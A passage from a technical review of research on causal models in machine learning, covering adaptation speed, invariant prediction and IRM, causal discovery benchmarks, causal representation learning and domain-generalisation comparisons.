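| Painkillers → disease | Share of people who take painkillers | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | Share of takers who are ill | 64% | 87% |
| | Share of non-takers who are ill | 2.3% | 8.3% |

Although both models fit the original records, the outbreak changes one number in the causal model and all three in the reversed one.

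The gap grows with the number of values. Bengio and colleagues consider a variable A that causes B, where each has N possible values. The table for P(A) has N − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to one. The table for P(B | A) has N rows of this kind, so N(N − 1) free numbers. If only the distribution of A changes, the causal model must relearn N − 1 numbers. The reversed model stores P(B) and P(A | B), and Bayes' rule shows why both usually change:

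P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

The reversed model must therefore relearn (N − 1) + N(N − 1) = N² − 1 numbers. If each variable can take ten values, the causal model must relearn 9 numbers and the reversed model generally 99.

Bengio and colleagues tested whether this affects learning. They trained both models on plenty of data, changed the distribution of A, and let the models adjust to new examples one at a time. They did this with 100 changes to each of 100 starting distributions, for 10,000 runs in total. After each example they measured how much probability each model gave to a large set of fresh data. The causal model adapted faster, and its lead was greatest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough examples, the reversed model caught up. So the experiment supports the claim that a causal model helps when learning from little data, but an agent with abundant data from the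 new conditions would gain much less.

Counting numbers is only a rough guide to speed. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the usual bounds for gradient descent, the standard training method, do not depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on the distance between the parameters' old and new values. When the cause's distribution changes, the causal model still comes out ahead:

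δ(reversed) ≥ K × δ(causal)

Here δ is the squared distance each model's parameters must travel, and K is the number of values each variable can take.

But if the change affects how the cause produces the effect, the reversed model can adapt faster. In the ten-value example, the causal model would have to relearn 90 numbers, only slightly fewer than the reversed model's 99. Le Priol and colleagues simulated changes that made the effect independent of its cause, with 20 values for each variable. Depending on how they generated the original distributions, either the reversed model adapted faster or neither model had a consistent lead. This refuted the conjecture that the causal model always adapts faster. In the simulations where the reversed model adapted faster, its lead was smaller than the causal model's lead after a change to the cause, so the causal model was still faster on average over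 an even mix of both changes.

Experiments with more variables further supported the argument. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) generated data from systems of 10 and 20 variables. They trained models with one small neural network per variable, which took as input either all the other variables or only that variable's direct causes. When data were scarce, the models restricted to direct causes adapted fastest, even compared with a model trained specifically to adapt quickly. Their advantage was larger when each variable had few direct causes. However, the researchers gave every model the right variables and left no common causes hidden.

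A model made of separate parts can also combine datasets that recorded different variables. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) note in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* that someone who knows the causal graph never needs to observe all the variables together. It is enough to have a dataset for each variable that also includes its direct causes, learn each mechanism from that data, and multiply the results. But they add that some graphs without causal arrows also allow this, so the advantage is not unique to causal models.

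### Predicting from direct causes

The argument so far concerns how fast a model can adapt, but sometimes a system must cope with new conditions before seeing any examples of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that interventions on variables other than the target Y leave its factor, P(Y | direct causes of Y), unchanged. A rule that predicts Y from all its direct causes should therefore be equally accurate in every environment (a set of conditions in which someone collects data).

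A rule that leaves out a direct cause may lose this property. A rule that replaces a direct cause with a more distant one may also lose it, because an intervention along the chain can break the connection.

Peters and colleagues use this to search for causes. Their method tests whether each possible set of predictors has the same relation to the target in all the environments, and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. The true set of direct causes will pass with high probability, so these variables are very likely real causes. The analyst does not need to know how the environments differ. If the environments are too alike, many sets will pass and the method may report nothing.

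Invariance also gives a worst-case guarantee. Let S be a set of predictors whose relation to Y is the same everywhere. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that the rule

f(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

has the smallest possible worst-case squared error over all test conditions that preserve this relation. Those conditions include some in which all the other variables have become pure noise, where any rule that relies on them can only do worse.

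In the medical assistant example, the guarantee requires giving up some accuracy in ordinary conditions. Painkillers are an effect of the disease, so a rule restricted to direct causes must ignore them. If the assistant has no other information about people, its best remaining rule is to declare everyone healthy, which is right for 900 people in 1,000 with or without the standing prescriptions. The painkiller rule was right for 935 in training but only 100 when everyone had a prescription. Ignoring painkillers therefore means 35 fewer correct diagnoses in ordinary conditions, but 800 more when everyone has a prescription.

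Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad case is. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse an example in which one predictor is an effect of the target and the strength of that effect varies between tasks. If the strengths average out to zero, ignoring this predictor works better on average than pooling all the training data and using every predictor. If the strengths usually have the same sign, ignoring it is better only when they vary enough. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) adds that even among stable predictors, using all of them may not give the best worst-case performance.

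Predicting only from causes is also different from using a causal model. Doctors need symptoms to diagnose an illness, even though symptoms are its effects, as *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) points out. To infer a cause from its effects, Schölkopf and colleagues suggested in 2012 learning how the cause produces those effects, then working backwards with Bayes' rule. During the outbreak, an assistant with the whole causal model could update the illness rate from 10% to 30% and calculate that 87% of people taking painkillers are now ill, rather than relying on the old figure of 64%.

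### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant prediction needs a list of variables to choose from, but a photograph provides only pixels, and no single pixel is a cause that a method could select. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to recognise the backgrounds and fails on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one collection of pictures stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow.

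Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), tries to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error. IRM divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It then solves:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

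Rᵉ is the error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ kept the background, the best classifier for the first collection would give grass less weight than the best one for the second, so no single w could satisfy the condition.

A small example shows how the condition picks out causes. Let X₁ cause Y and Y cause X₂, with random noise of variance σ² in both X₁ and the step from X₁ to Y, and of variance 1 in the step from Y to X₂. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is:

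Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ × σ² / (σ² + 1)

When σ² is 10, the weight on X₂ is about 0.91, and when σ² is 20, it is about 0.95. The best prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both cases. A model fitted to the pooled data would put nearly all the weight on X₂, and its predictions would be very wrong if someone later set X₂ to a million.

The full problem is too hard to solve directly, since each environment requires a search for its own best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w as multiplication by 1 and add a penalty:

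minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇ Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to w at w = 1

The gradient measures whether making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in that environment. If so, the classifier is not the best one for that environment, and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 were labelled 0 and the digits 5 to 9 were labelled 1, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 75%. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label for 80% of the digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and was right 87.4% of the time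 in training but 17.1% in the test. A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. An ordinary network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% in the test, so the IRM network had learned to ignore most of the colour without anyone identifying colour as the problem. Because the researchers designed the task so that colour would mislead, it provides little evidence of how often real data do so, which later benchmarks examined.

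Arjovsky and colleagues also give a reason to expect ordinary training to do well on many real tasks. In the dialogue that ends their paper, a fictional student argues that people usually label a picture by looking at it. The pixels then cause the label, and the rule connecting them may be much the same everywhere. The 2012 paper treated digit recognition as the reverse case, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image. Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the label records what the writer intended or what a later viewer saw.

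Theorists soon found that IRM's objective often fails to pick out the invariant features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assume unlimited data, so any failure must come from the objective. In their linear model, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features. Otherwise, its solution relies on those features. The coloured digits experiment had two environments and one misleading feature, so it appears to meet this condition, although the theorem does not cover it directly. For images and other complex data, the researchers expect far more environment-dependent features than environments.

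Without the linear assumption, they prove that some predictors nearly satisfy IRM and look almost perfect in training, yet behave like ordinary predictors when conditions differ enough from training. If the misleading correlations reverse, such a predictor gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that IRM's objective gives little reason to reject these predictors, but not that training would find one. A correct causal model could still be valuable, but asking for invariance across a few environments is a weak way to get one.

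### A network with separate modules

Another approach is to build the separation into the network and let training decide what each part does. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Goyal, Lamb and colleagues motivate this with the example of bouncing balls, which move independently except when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network, which updates a memory at each step of a sequence, connects every part of that memory to every other. To keep six independent processes separate, it would have to learn to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero.

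Their design uses several small recurrent modules, each with its own memory and parameters. At every step, each module compares its current state with the input and with a blank. Only a fixed number of modules, those to which the input is most relevant, read it and update their memories by their own rules. The others keep their memories unchanged. The selected modules can then collect information from any of the modules through attention, which weights each source by its relevance.

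These modular networks often performed better when conditions changed. One task was to reproduce a short sequence after a run of blank steps. After training with 50 blank steps, the modular network still made no errors with 200. The error of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, rose from zero to at least 3.56 on the researchers' scale, and that of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to 0.54. A modular network trained on four balls also predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size did not close the gap.

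Other results were more mixed. The researchers trained networks to read small images of digits pixel by pixel, then tested them on enlarged images. The modular network's accuracy ranged from 22% to 38%, depending on how many modules could be active, compared with 23% for the transformer.

These experiments support sparse, modular designs more clearly than causal ones. Inactive modules preserve their memories by design, which would help a network remember information over longer delays whether or not any module matched a cause in the world. Goyal and colleagues showed that different modules became active at different stages of a task. They did not show that intervening on one module had the same effect as intervening on one real mechanism, which would be needed to demonstrate an implicit causal model.

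### What the argument cannot do without

The worst-case guarantee for invariant predictors no longer holds if the target's own mechanism changes. The assistant that declares everyone healthy is right for 900 people in 1,000 only while one in ten is ill. If an epidemic makes 60% of them ill, it is right for 400. Arjovsky and colleagues can allow the amount of noise in the target to vary within limits, but the target's average response to its causes must stay the same. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot confirm that the relation will hold in the test, and they doubt that anyone can prove much about unseen conditions without assuming something of this kind. The argument about fast adaptation is less vulnerable to such a change, because a model that has seen some data from the epidemic can relearn the illness rate and keep everything else.

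Hidden causes are a more common problem. In the earlier bacon example, something other than the smoke alarm disturbs the neighbours with probability 0.20. Suppose this is a dog missing from the data, and that in another street it barks enough to raise the 0.20 to 0.60. The probability that the neighbours are disturbed when the alarm sounds then rises from 0.74 to 0.87, though alarms disturb people exactly as before. A hidden cause does not shift the prediction in this way if it acts independently of the observed causes and is equally common everywhere, so the argument can still hold when some causes are unobserved. But Machlanski and colleagues think datasets rarely contain all the causes of their target. They add that effects and other non-causal predictors may be stable across the environments that matter, in which case a system that uses all the predictors can outperform one that uses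 only causes.

Every version of the argument depends on a suitable choice of variables, because whether a change is sparse depends on how the world is described. Bengio and colleagues demonstrate this by hiding A and B and giving the learner two mixtures of them. When the mixtures combine A and B equally, changing A alone alters both mixtures, and a model with an arrow from one mixture to the other adapts no faster than a model with the arrow reversed. The researchers trained a system to undo the mixing, but it had to find only a single angle. A camera image mixes the positions, shapes and lighting of many objects across hundreds of thousands of pixels, and Schölkopf and colleagues regard recovering causal variables from such data as a central problem for the approach.

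## 2018 to 2026: attempts to learn causal models from data, and why it is hard

The causal models in the last section adapted quickly because they already had the right arrows. Finding the right arrows is called causal discovery, and its difficulty was one of Everitt's reasons for answering "no". Causal discovery may matter even to engineers who never draw a graph, since Richens and Everitt argue that transfer learning contains a hidden causal discovery problem.

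Two variables are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with even odds, and that they agree 90% of the time. Perhaps X causes Y, and Y copies X nine times in ten. Perhaps Y causes X, and X does the copying. Or perhaps a hidden variable causes both, so that X always copies it and Y copies it nine times in ten. In all three cases, 45% of the records show two ones, 45% show two zeros, and each kind of mismatch makes up 5%. A million records would fit all three equally well, but interventions have different effects:

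| What is true | Chance that X = 1 after do(Y = 1) | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who forces Y to 1 twenty times should see X equal 1 about 18 times if Y causes X, and about 10 times if not. Twenty trials are nearly always enough to tell. If Y does not cause X, a similar experiment on X distinguishes the other two cases.

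### What records can rule out

Records of more variables contain more clues about what causes what. Suppose A causes B and B causes C. A and C are then correlated, but by the Markov condition, someone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A. The same is true if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C. These three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. The pattern is different if A and C both cause B. A and C are then unrelated until someone learns B, just as two possible causes of a smoke alarm become competing explanations once it sounds.

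Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same cases where two unlinked variables both point to a third. A method that relies only on these patterns can at best find the set of equivalent graphs that contains the true one, however many records it has.

The medical assistant's graph shows how much this can leave undetermined. Its arrows run from demographics to disease, from disease to symptoms and painkillers, and from painkillers to symptoms. No two unlinked variables point to the same third one, so the records don't fix the direction of any arrow. There are 543 possible graphs on four variables, and unlimited records would narrow them to eight, including some in which painkillers cause the disease.

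Experiments can rule out more of the eight graphs. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that experiments identify the whole graph if, for every arrow, some experiment intervenes on exactly one of the two variables it joins. For the medical graph, intervening on the disease and on painkillers would be enough. Researchers aren't allowed to give people a disease, but a trial that assigned painkillers at random would by itself reduce the eight graphs to two. Those two differ only in the direction of the arrow between demographics and the disease. If the demographic variable is age, the arrow must point to the disease, because a disease can't change someone's age.

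The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues is broader, because it allows for hidden common causes and covers the size of effects as well as the direction of arrows. Under the theorem, data from one level of the hierarchy are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. Exceptions exist but have measure zero, so a structural causal model picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one. Bareinboim and colleagues connect the result with "no causes in, no causes out", a saying of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

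The theorem limits what can be learned from records alone. An agent that acts on its surroundings collects data about interventions, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from using that data to answer questions about the same interventions.

### Searching and assuming

Even finding the right set of equivalent graphs requires a large search. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and checking a billion per second would take more than 130 years. Practical methods therefore avoid checking them all. Some test pairs of variables for independence and delete the links between those that appear independent, while others start with one graph and repeatedly make the change that most improves the fit.

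In 2018 Zheng and colleagues found a way to treat the search as an ordinary optimisation problem, as Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arrow*, recount. Their method, NOTEARS, gives every possible arrow a strength and adjusts all the strengths gradually, much as one trains a neural network. The difficulty is to keep the arrows from forming a loop. NOTEARS does this with a formula that changes smoothly with the strengths:

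h(W) = trace(e^(W∘W)) − d

Here W is the table of strengths, W∘W is the same table with each entry squared, and d is the number of variables. The trace, which is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, adds up every route that leads from a variable back to itself, so h is zero exactly when there are no loops.

A better search still can't distinguish between equivalent graphs. Doing so from records requires an assumption about the mechanisms. One method assumes that noise is added to the effect and is independent of the cause. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus 1 if a coin lands heads, or just X if it lands tails. The amount added is 0 or 1 with even odds, whatever the value of X. If Y caused X instead, the noise would depend on Y, because X could be 3 or 4 when Y is 4 but must be 6 when Y is 7. Only an arrow from X to Y therefore fits the assumption. The method fails when the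 relation is a straight line and everything follows a bell curve, because the records then fit both directions equally well.

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists several assumptions of this kind and warns that real mechanisms may violate them. It also questions a more basic assumption, faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. In the medical example, the disease worsens symptoms directly but also leads people to take painkillers, which relieve them. If the two effects cancelled exactly, disease and symptoms would look unrelated, and a method that tests for independence might delete the link. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation is common and hard to distinguish from it in a small dataset.

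### Benchmarks that are too easy

Nobody knows the full causal graph of most real systems, so researchers usually test their methods on simulated ones, which can contain accidental clues to the causal order. Suppose X has a variance of 1, Y is X plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and Z is Y plus more noise of the same kind. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance puts causes before effects.

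Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that variance tends to grow in this way in commonly used simulations. A simple method that sorted variables by variance and then chose the arrows by regression could match some of the leading optimisation methods. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled all the variables to have the same variance, those leading methods no longer found the right graph, or even one equivalent to it. In real data, variance depends on the choice of units, so heights in centimetres have 10,000 times the variance of the same heights in metres.

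More recent tests vary the simulations. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. A thousand were randomly generated, a hundred imitated everyday processes such as households' responses to wildfire smoke, and a hundred contained scientific formulas. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the arrows it proposes that are correct with the share of the true arrows it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

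One control puts the variables in a random order before using regression. Given 1,000 records from each system, the control averaged 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 on the three groups. NOTEARS averaged 0.28, 0.20 and 0.18, so by this measure it was no better than a random order. However, it drew far fewer false arrows, and its graphs for the random systems needed about half as many corrections as the control's. GIES, an older search method, scored much higher, at 0.48, 0.55 and 0.47. The records therefore contain causal information, but methods differ greatly in how much of it they find.

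On systems of 30 variables, most of the improvement from adding records came between 100 and 1,000 records, and scores levelled off after about 2,000. We would expect this if the remaining errors come largely from wrong assumptions or equivalent graphs, though a method's design can also limit its scores.

### Finding the variables

All these methods start from a table with one column for each variable. A robot gets camera images instead, and has to work out what the variables are. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 and 2019 that this is impossible without further assumptions, even in the simple case where the underlying factors are independent.

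Suppose a camera records an object whose height and brightness vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread. Now define two new quantities:

(height + brightness) / √2 and (height − brightness) / √2

The new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model built on them can therefore produce exactly the same images as one built on height and brightness, so the images provide no evidence for one model over the other. Locatello and colleagues proved that independent factors with any continuous distribution can be mixed in infinitely many ways like this. Their theorem applies to a learner that has only the images, with no labels, no interventions and no restrictions on how the factors produce an image.

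Later theorems supply what is missing. They show that certain kinds of extra data make the factors identifiable, which means that unlimited data would determine them up to harmless changes such as their order or scale. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods that rest on such theorems:

| Method | What it requires | What it should recover |
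|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A separate dataset for an intervention on each factor; factors related by straight lines with bell-curve noise; no noise in the images | The factors and the graph between them |
| Multiview | Several kinds of measurement that depend on overlapping sets of factors, each without loss of information | The group of factors that the measurements share |
| CITRIS | A sequence over time, with a record of which factor someone changed at each step; no factor may affect another within a step | Each factor separately |

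The test system was a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. Its five factors were the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two filters. A computer set all five, so the researchers knew the right answers and could make the factors influence one another exactly as each method assumed. They also trained a simulator to produce similar images without the noise.

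The contrastive method received 60,000 images. On simulated images, the factors it found had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true factors, and its graph needed two corrections. On real images, the correlation fell to 0.29 and the graph needed an average of 7.6 corrections, with only ten possible pairs among the five factors. The real images differed mainly in having noise from the flickering light and the sensors, which the method's theory does not account for.

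CITRIS failed on both real and simulated data. Its match with the true factors averaged 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The multiview method recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when one of its measurements was almost exactly the angle. Both methods did about as badly without the noise as with it, so noise can't be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for better settings and consulted the methods' authors, but could not rule out that another network design or more data would have helped.

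An ordinary network trained on labelled examples could read both the colours and the angles from the images, so the images did contain the information. The hard part was discovering the factors without being told what they were, and an agent that gets labels from people faces an easier problem. The test also doesn't show whether real causes are related in the way the theorems require, because a computer generated those relations. Gamella and colleagues point out that passing the test would have proved little. Failing is more informative, because a method that can't handle five known factors in a closed box is unlikely to handle a more complicated setting such as a kitchen.

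### Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent that can act can choose what data to collect. Zhao and colleagues designed one that looks for the most informative interventions. Their example is a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. A single causal graph would be wrong in one of the two cases, so the agent learns a collection of graphs and a rule for when each applies.

For every pair of variables, the agent keeps an estimate of the probability that one directly causes the other in the current conditions. It then earns a reward for intervening where these estimates are uncertain:

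reward = Σ H(Mᵢⱼ)

Mᵢⱼ is the estimated probability of an arrow from variable i to variable j, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.08 bits. The agent changes variable i, then compares how likely the new value of variable j was with and without the intervention. It raises Mᵢⱼ if the intervention made that value more likely and lowers Mᵢⱼ if the intervention made it less likely.

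Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in two simulations. One contained objects whose influence on each other changed with their state, and the other was a robot arm with magnetic objects. In the first, they added noise to some variables and measured how well the agent predicted what would happen in unfamiliar states. In the setting where it did best, it was right 63% of the time, against 58% for the next best method, which also learned several graphs but did not choose its own experiments. This lead is weak evidence, because the new agent's results had a standard deviation of 14 points across eight runs. Its lead over a plain neural network, which scored 31%, is much more convincing.

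The value of choosing experiments is less clear than the value of having several graphs. A version of the agent that didn't check its interventions scored only 48% in the same setting, but did slightly better than the full agent in another. Some evidence that varied actions are important comes from *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026), which found that they mattered more than the quality of the learned graph.

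Zhao and colleagues' proof that the agent can find the right graphs assumes that the agent can intervene on one end of every arrow. It also assumes that pooling data from different conditions would reveal every arrow that exists in any of them. The agent starts with a list of variables, so it doesn't face the problem of the light tunnel. Zhao and colleagues also note that no series of actions can reach some states of the real world, and that experiments have downsides. A household robot can push a door with little risk, but it shouldn't cause a gas leak to learn its effects.

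### Networks trained on simulated causes

Another recent approach is to train a neural network to do causal discovery. Researchers generate random causal systems, simulate a table of records from each, and train the network to predict each system's graph from its table. The trained network can then propose a graph for a new table without running a new search. Thompson and colleagues trained their network, Arrow, on more than 100 million simulated tasks with up to 100 variables each.

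Arrow divides the problem in two. It estimates the probability νⱼₖ that variables j and k are linked at all, and gives each variable a score s for how early it comes in the causal order. The probability of an arrow from j to k is then:

P(j → k) = νⱼₖ × σ(sⱼ − sₖ)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If a link has a probability of 0.9 and the two scores are equal, each direction gets 0.45. In Arrow's final graph, every arrow points from the higher score to the lower one, so the graph can't contain a loop.

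On simulated data with the structure of four published biological networks, Arrow took about a hundredth of a second per table, while methods that start a new search for each table took between 2 and 18 seconds. Arrow's accuracy was uneven, with F1 scores of 0.56, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.08. Thompson and colleagues state that finding the true graph still requires the standard assumptions, including faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes.

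Other networks relax some of these limits. FoundCause also estimates which pairs of variables share a hidden cause. *TabCausal* (2026) describes a network that can use experimental records as well as observations, and warns that a narrow range of simulations would teach a network shortcuts. *CDFM* (2026) describes one trained on systems drawn from many different sets of assumptions, each of which makes the graph identifiable. Li and colleagues tested all three on their simulated systems and on 13 real datasets, using observations only:

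| Network | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The ranking on real data is the exact reverse of the ranking on random systems. FoundCause beat every other method in all three simulated groups, but on real data it scored only about as well as the random-order control had on simulations. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may do well on simulations partly because the simulations resemble their training data. However, the scores on real data are rough, because they vary widely from one dataset to the next and the "correct" graphs come from experts or earlier experiments that could be wrong. Blöbaum and colleagues report a much better F1 of 0.53 for FoundCause on 14 other datasets, some real and some partly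 simulated, though the next best method reached 0.52.

Replacing a fifth of the records with experimental ones raised TabCausal's score from 0.47 to 0.53 on the systems with scientific formulas and made no difference on the random systems. The experimental records helped less than the example of X and Y might suggest. A few experiments spread over dozens of variables provide little information about each.

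Training on simulations doesn't remove the basic obstacle either. Imagine an ideal network that has seen X cause Y in half its training systems and Y cause X in the other half. Given records in which the two agree 90% of the time, it has no reason to prefer either direction. Asked for the chance that X = 1 after do(Y = 1), it should average the two answers:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

This is wrong whichever causal direction is true, and more records won't change it. If X caused Y in nearly all the training systems, the network would output a value close to 0.5 with confidence, but that confidence would come from the designers' choice of simulations.

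The same limit applies to networks that estimate the effect of one treatment without learning a causal graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) compared three of these networks with conventional methods on two partly simulated datasets based on a job-training study. The best network, CausalPFN, missed the average effect by 17% on the first dataset and 24% on the second. A carefully tuned conventional method missed by 28% and 4%, but took half an hour, compared with 18 seconds for CausalPFN. The other two networks recovered very little of the effect, with errors of 88% to 95%.

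CausalPFN's designers proved that its estimates approach the truth as records accumulate if and only if observations determine the effect in the systems it trained on. They ensured this by simulating only systems that meet conditions much like Kori and Russo's, with no unmeasured influences on both treatment and outcome. The job-training benchmark rules out such influences by design. An analyst with real records can't check for them, because records with and without a hidden cause may look the same.

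## 2020 to 2026: tests of causal predictors against ordinary ones

Engineers can use causal ideas without first recovering a causal graph, for instance by using invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to look for stable features. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for predicting in new conditions, some causal and some not. But they had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could say which methods worked best.

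### Ordinary training on images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine methods on the same seven image datasets. One method was ordinary training, and another was IRM, which both researchers had helped to invent. Each dataset was divided into several domains (another word for environments). In one dataset, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained each method on all but one of a dataset's domains, then tested it on the remaining one.

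Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. Researchers normally keep the settings that work best on held-out data resembling the test data, but in these tests the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Some earlier researchers did not report how they chose settings, so they might have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, compared three ways of choosing among them, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

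In the expanded 2021 version of their study, which covered 14 methods and 58,000 networks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints the scores for the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, on which IRM averaged 83.5% and ordinary training 85.5%. IRM did about as well as ordinary training on paintings but scored 4.4 points lower on cartoons.

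The near-tie arises partly because most of the methods behave like ordinary training at some settings, as IRM does when its penalty is zero. The datasets also gave the methods little opportunity to benefit from invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in the coloured digits, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog. The two researchers also used a larger network than some earlier studies, and suggest that doing better in the training domains is the main reason for doing better in new ones.

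How the researchers chose settings mattered more than which method they used. Ordinary training gained 2.3 points when they allowed themselves to choose settings using data from the test domain.

The result has held up in later studies. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several that also found ordinary training hard to beat. In one of them, from 2025, a better-tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all the recent methods on the same benchmark.

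### Sixteen tables of personal data

These tests could compare training methods but not causal and non-causal features, because a photograph has no separate columns to classify as causes or effects. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used tables instead. Its 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, hospital readmission and whether a person receives food stamps. The columns contain facts such as age and education, and the researchers could consult medical and social research on what causes what.

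They sorted the features into overlapping groups. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups and the main features were as follows:

| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may affect them too | Also obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, mental health, use of health services |
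| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, current health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.

Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each group of features, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost. They also tried methods designed for new domains, including IRM and risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between training domains. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy in the training domains. The main results came from about 42,000 models.

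In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains in seven tasks. Models with just the causal features did better on this measure only for hospital mortality. There the model predicted the more common outcome for everybody, which can make a predictor look very stable even if it isn't much use.

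Some of the causal lists were extremely short, such as the one for hospital mortality, which had 5 of 7,491 features. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. The comparison therefore partly measures the value of more information. The arguably causal lists are a fairer test, with 1,445 features for hospital mortality and 25 of 28 for food stamps. Models using these lists did better than those using the short lists in every task, within the margin of error, but still did not beat models using all the features.

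In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This was surprising because, on their own, the anti-causal features did no better in the training domains than giving everyone the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. A feature that is uninformative alone can still help when combined with others. For instance, high blood pressure might be a stronger sign of diabetes in someone who has few other reasons to have high blood pressure.

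The specialised causal methods did not help either. They need at least two large training domains, which eight of the tasks had, and they did not beat standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight. In three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a standard model with one of the causal lists. IRM may have found a similar set of features, or it may only have predicted equally badly.

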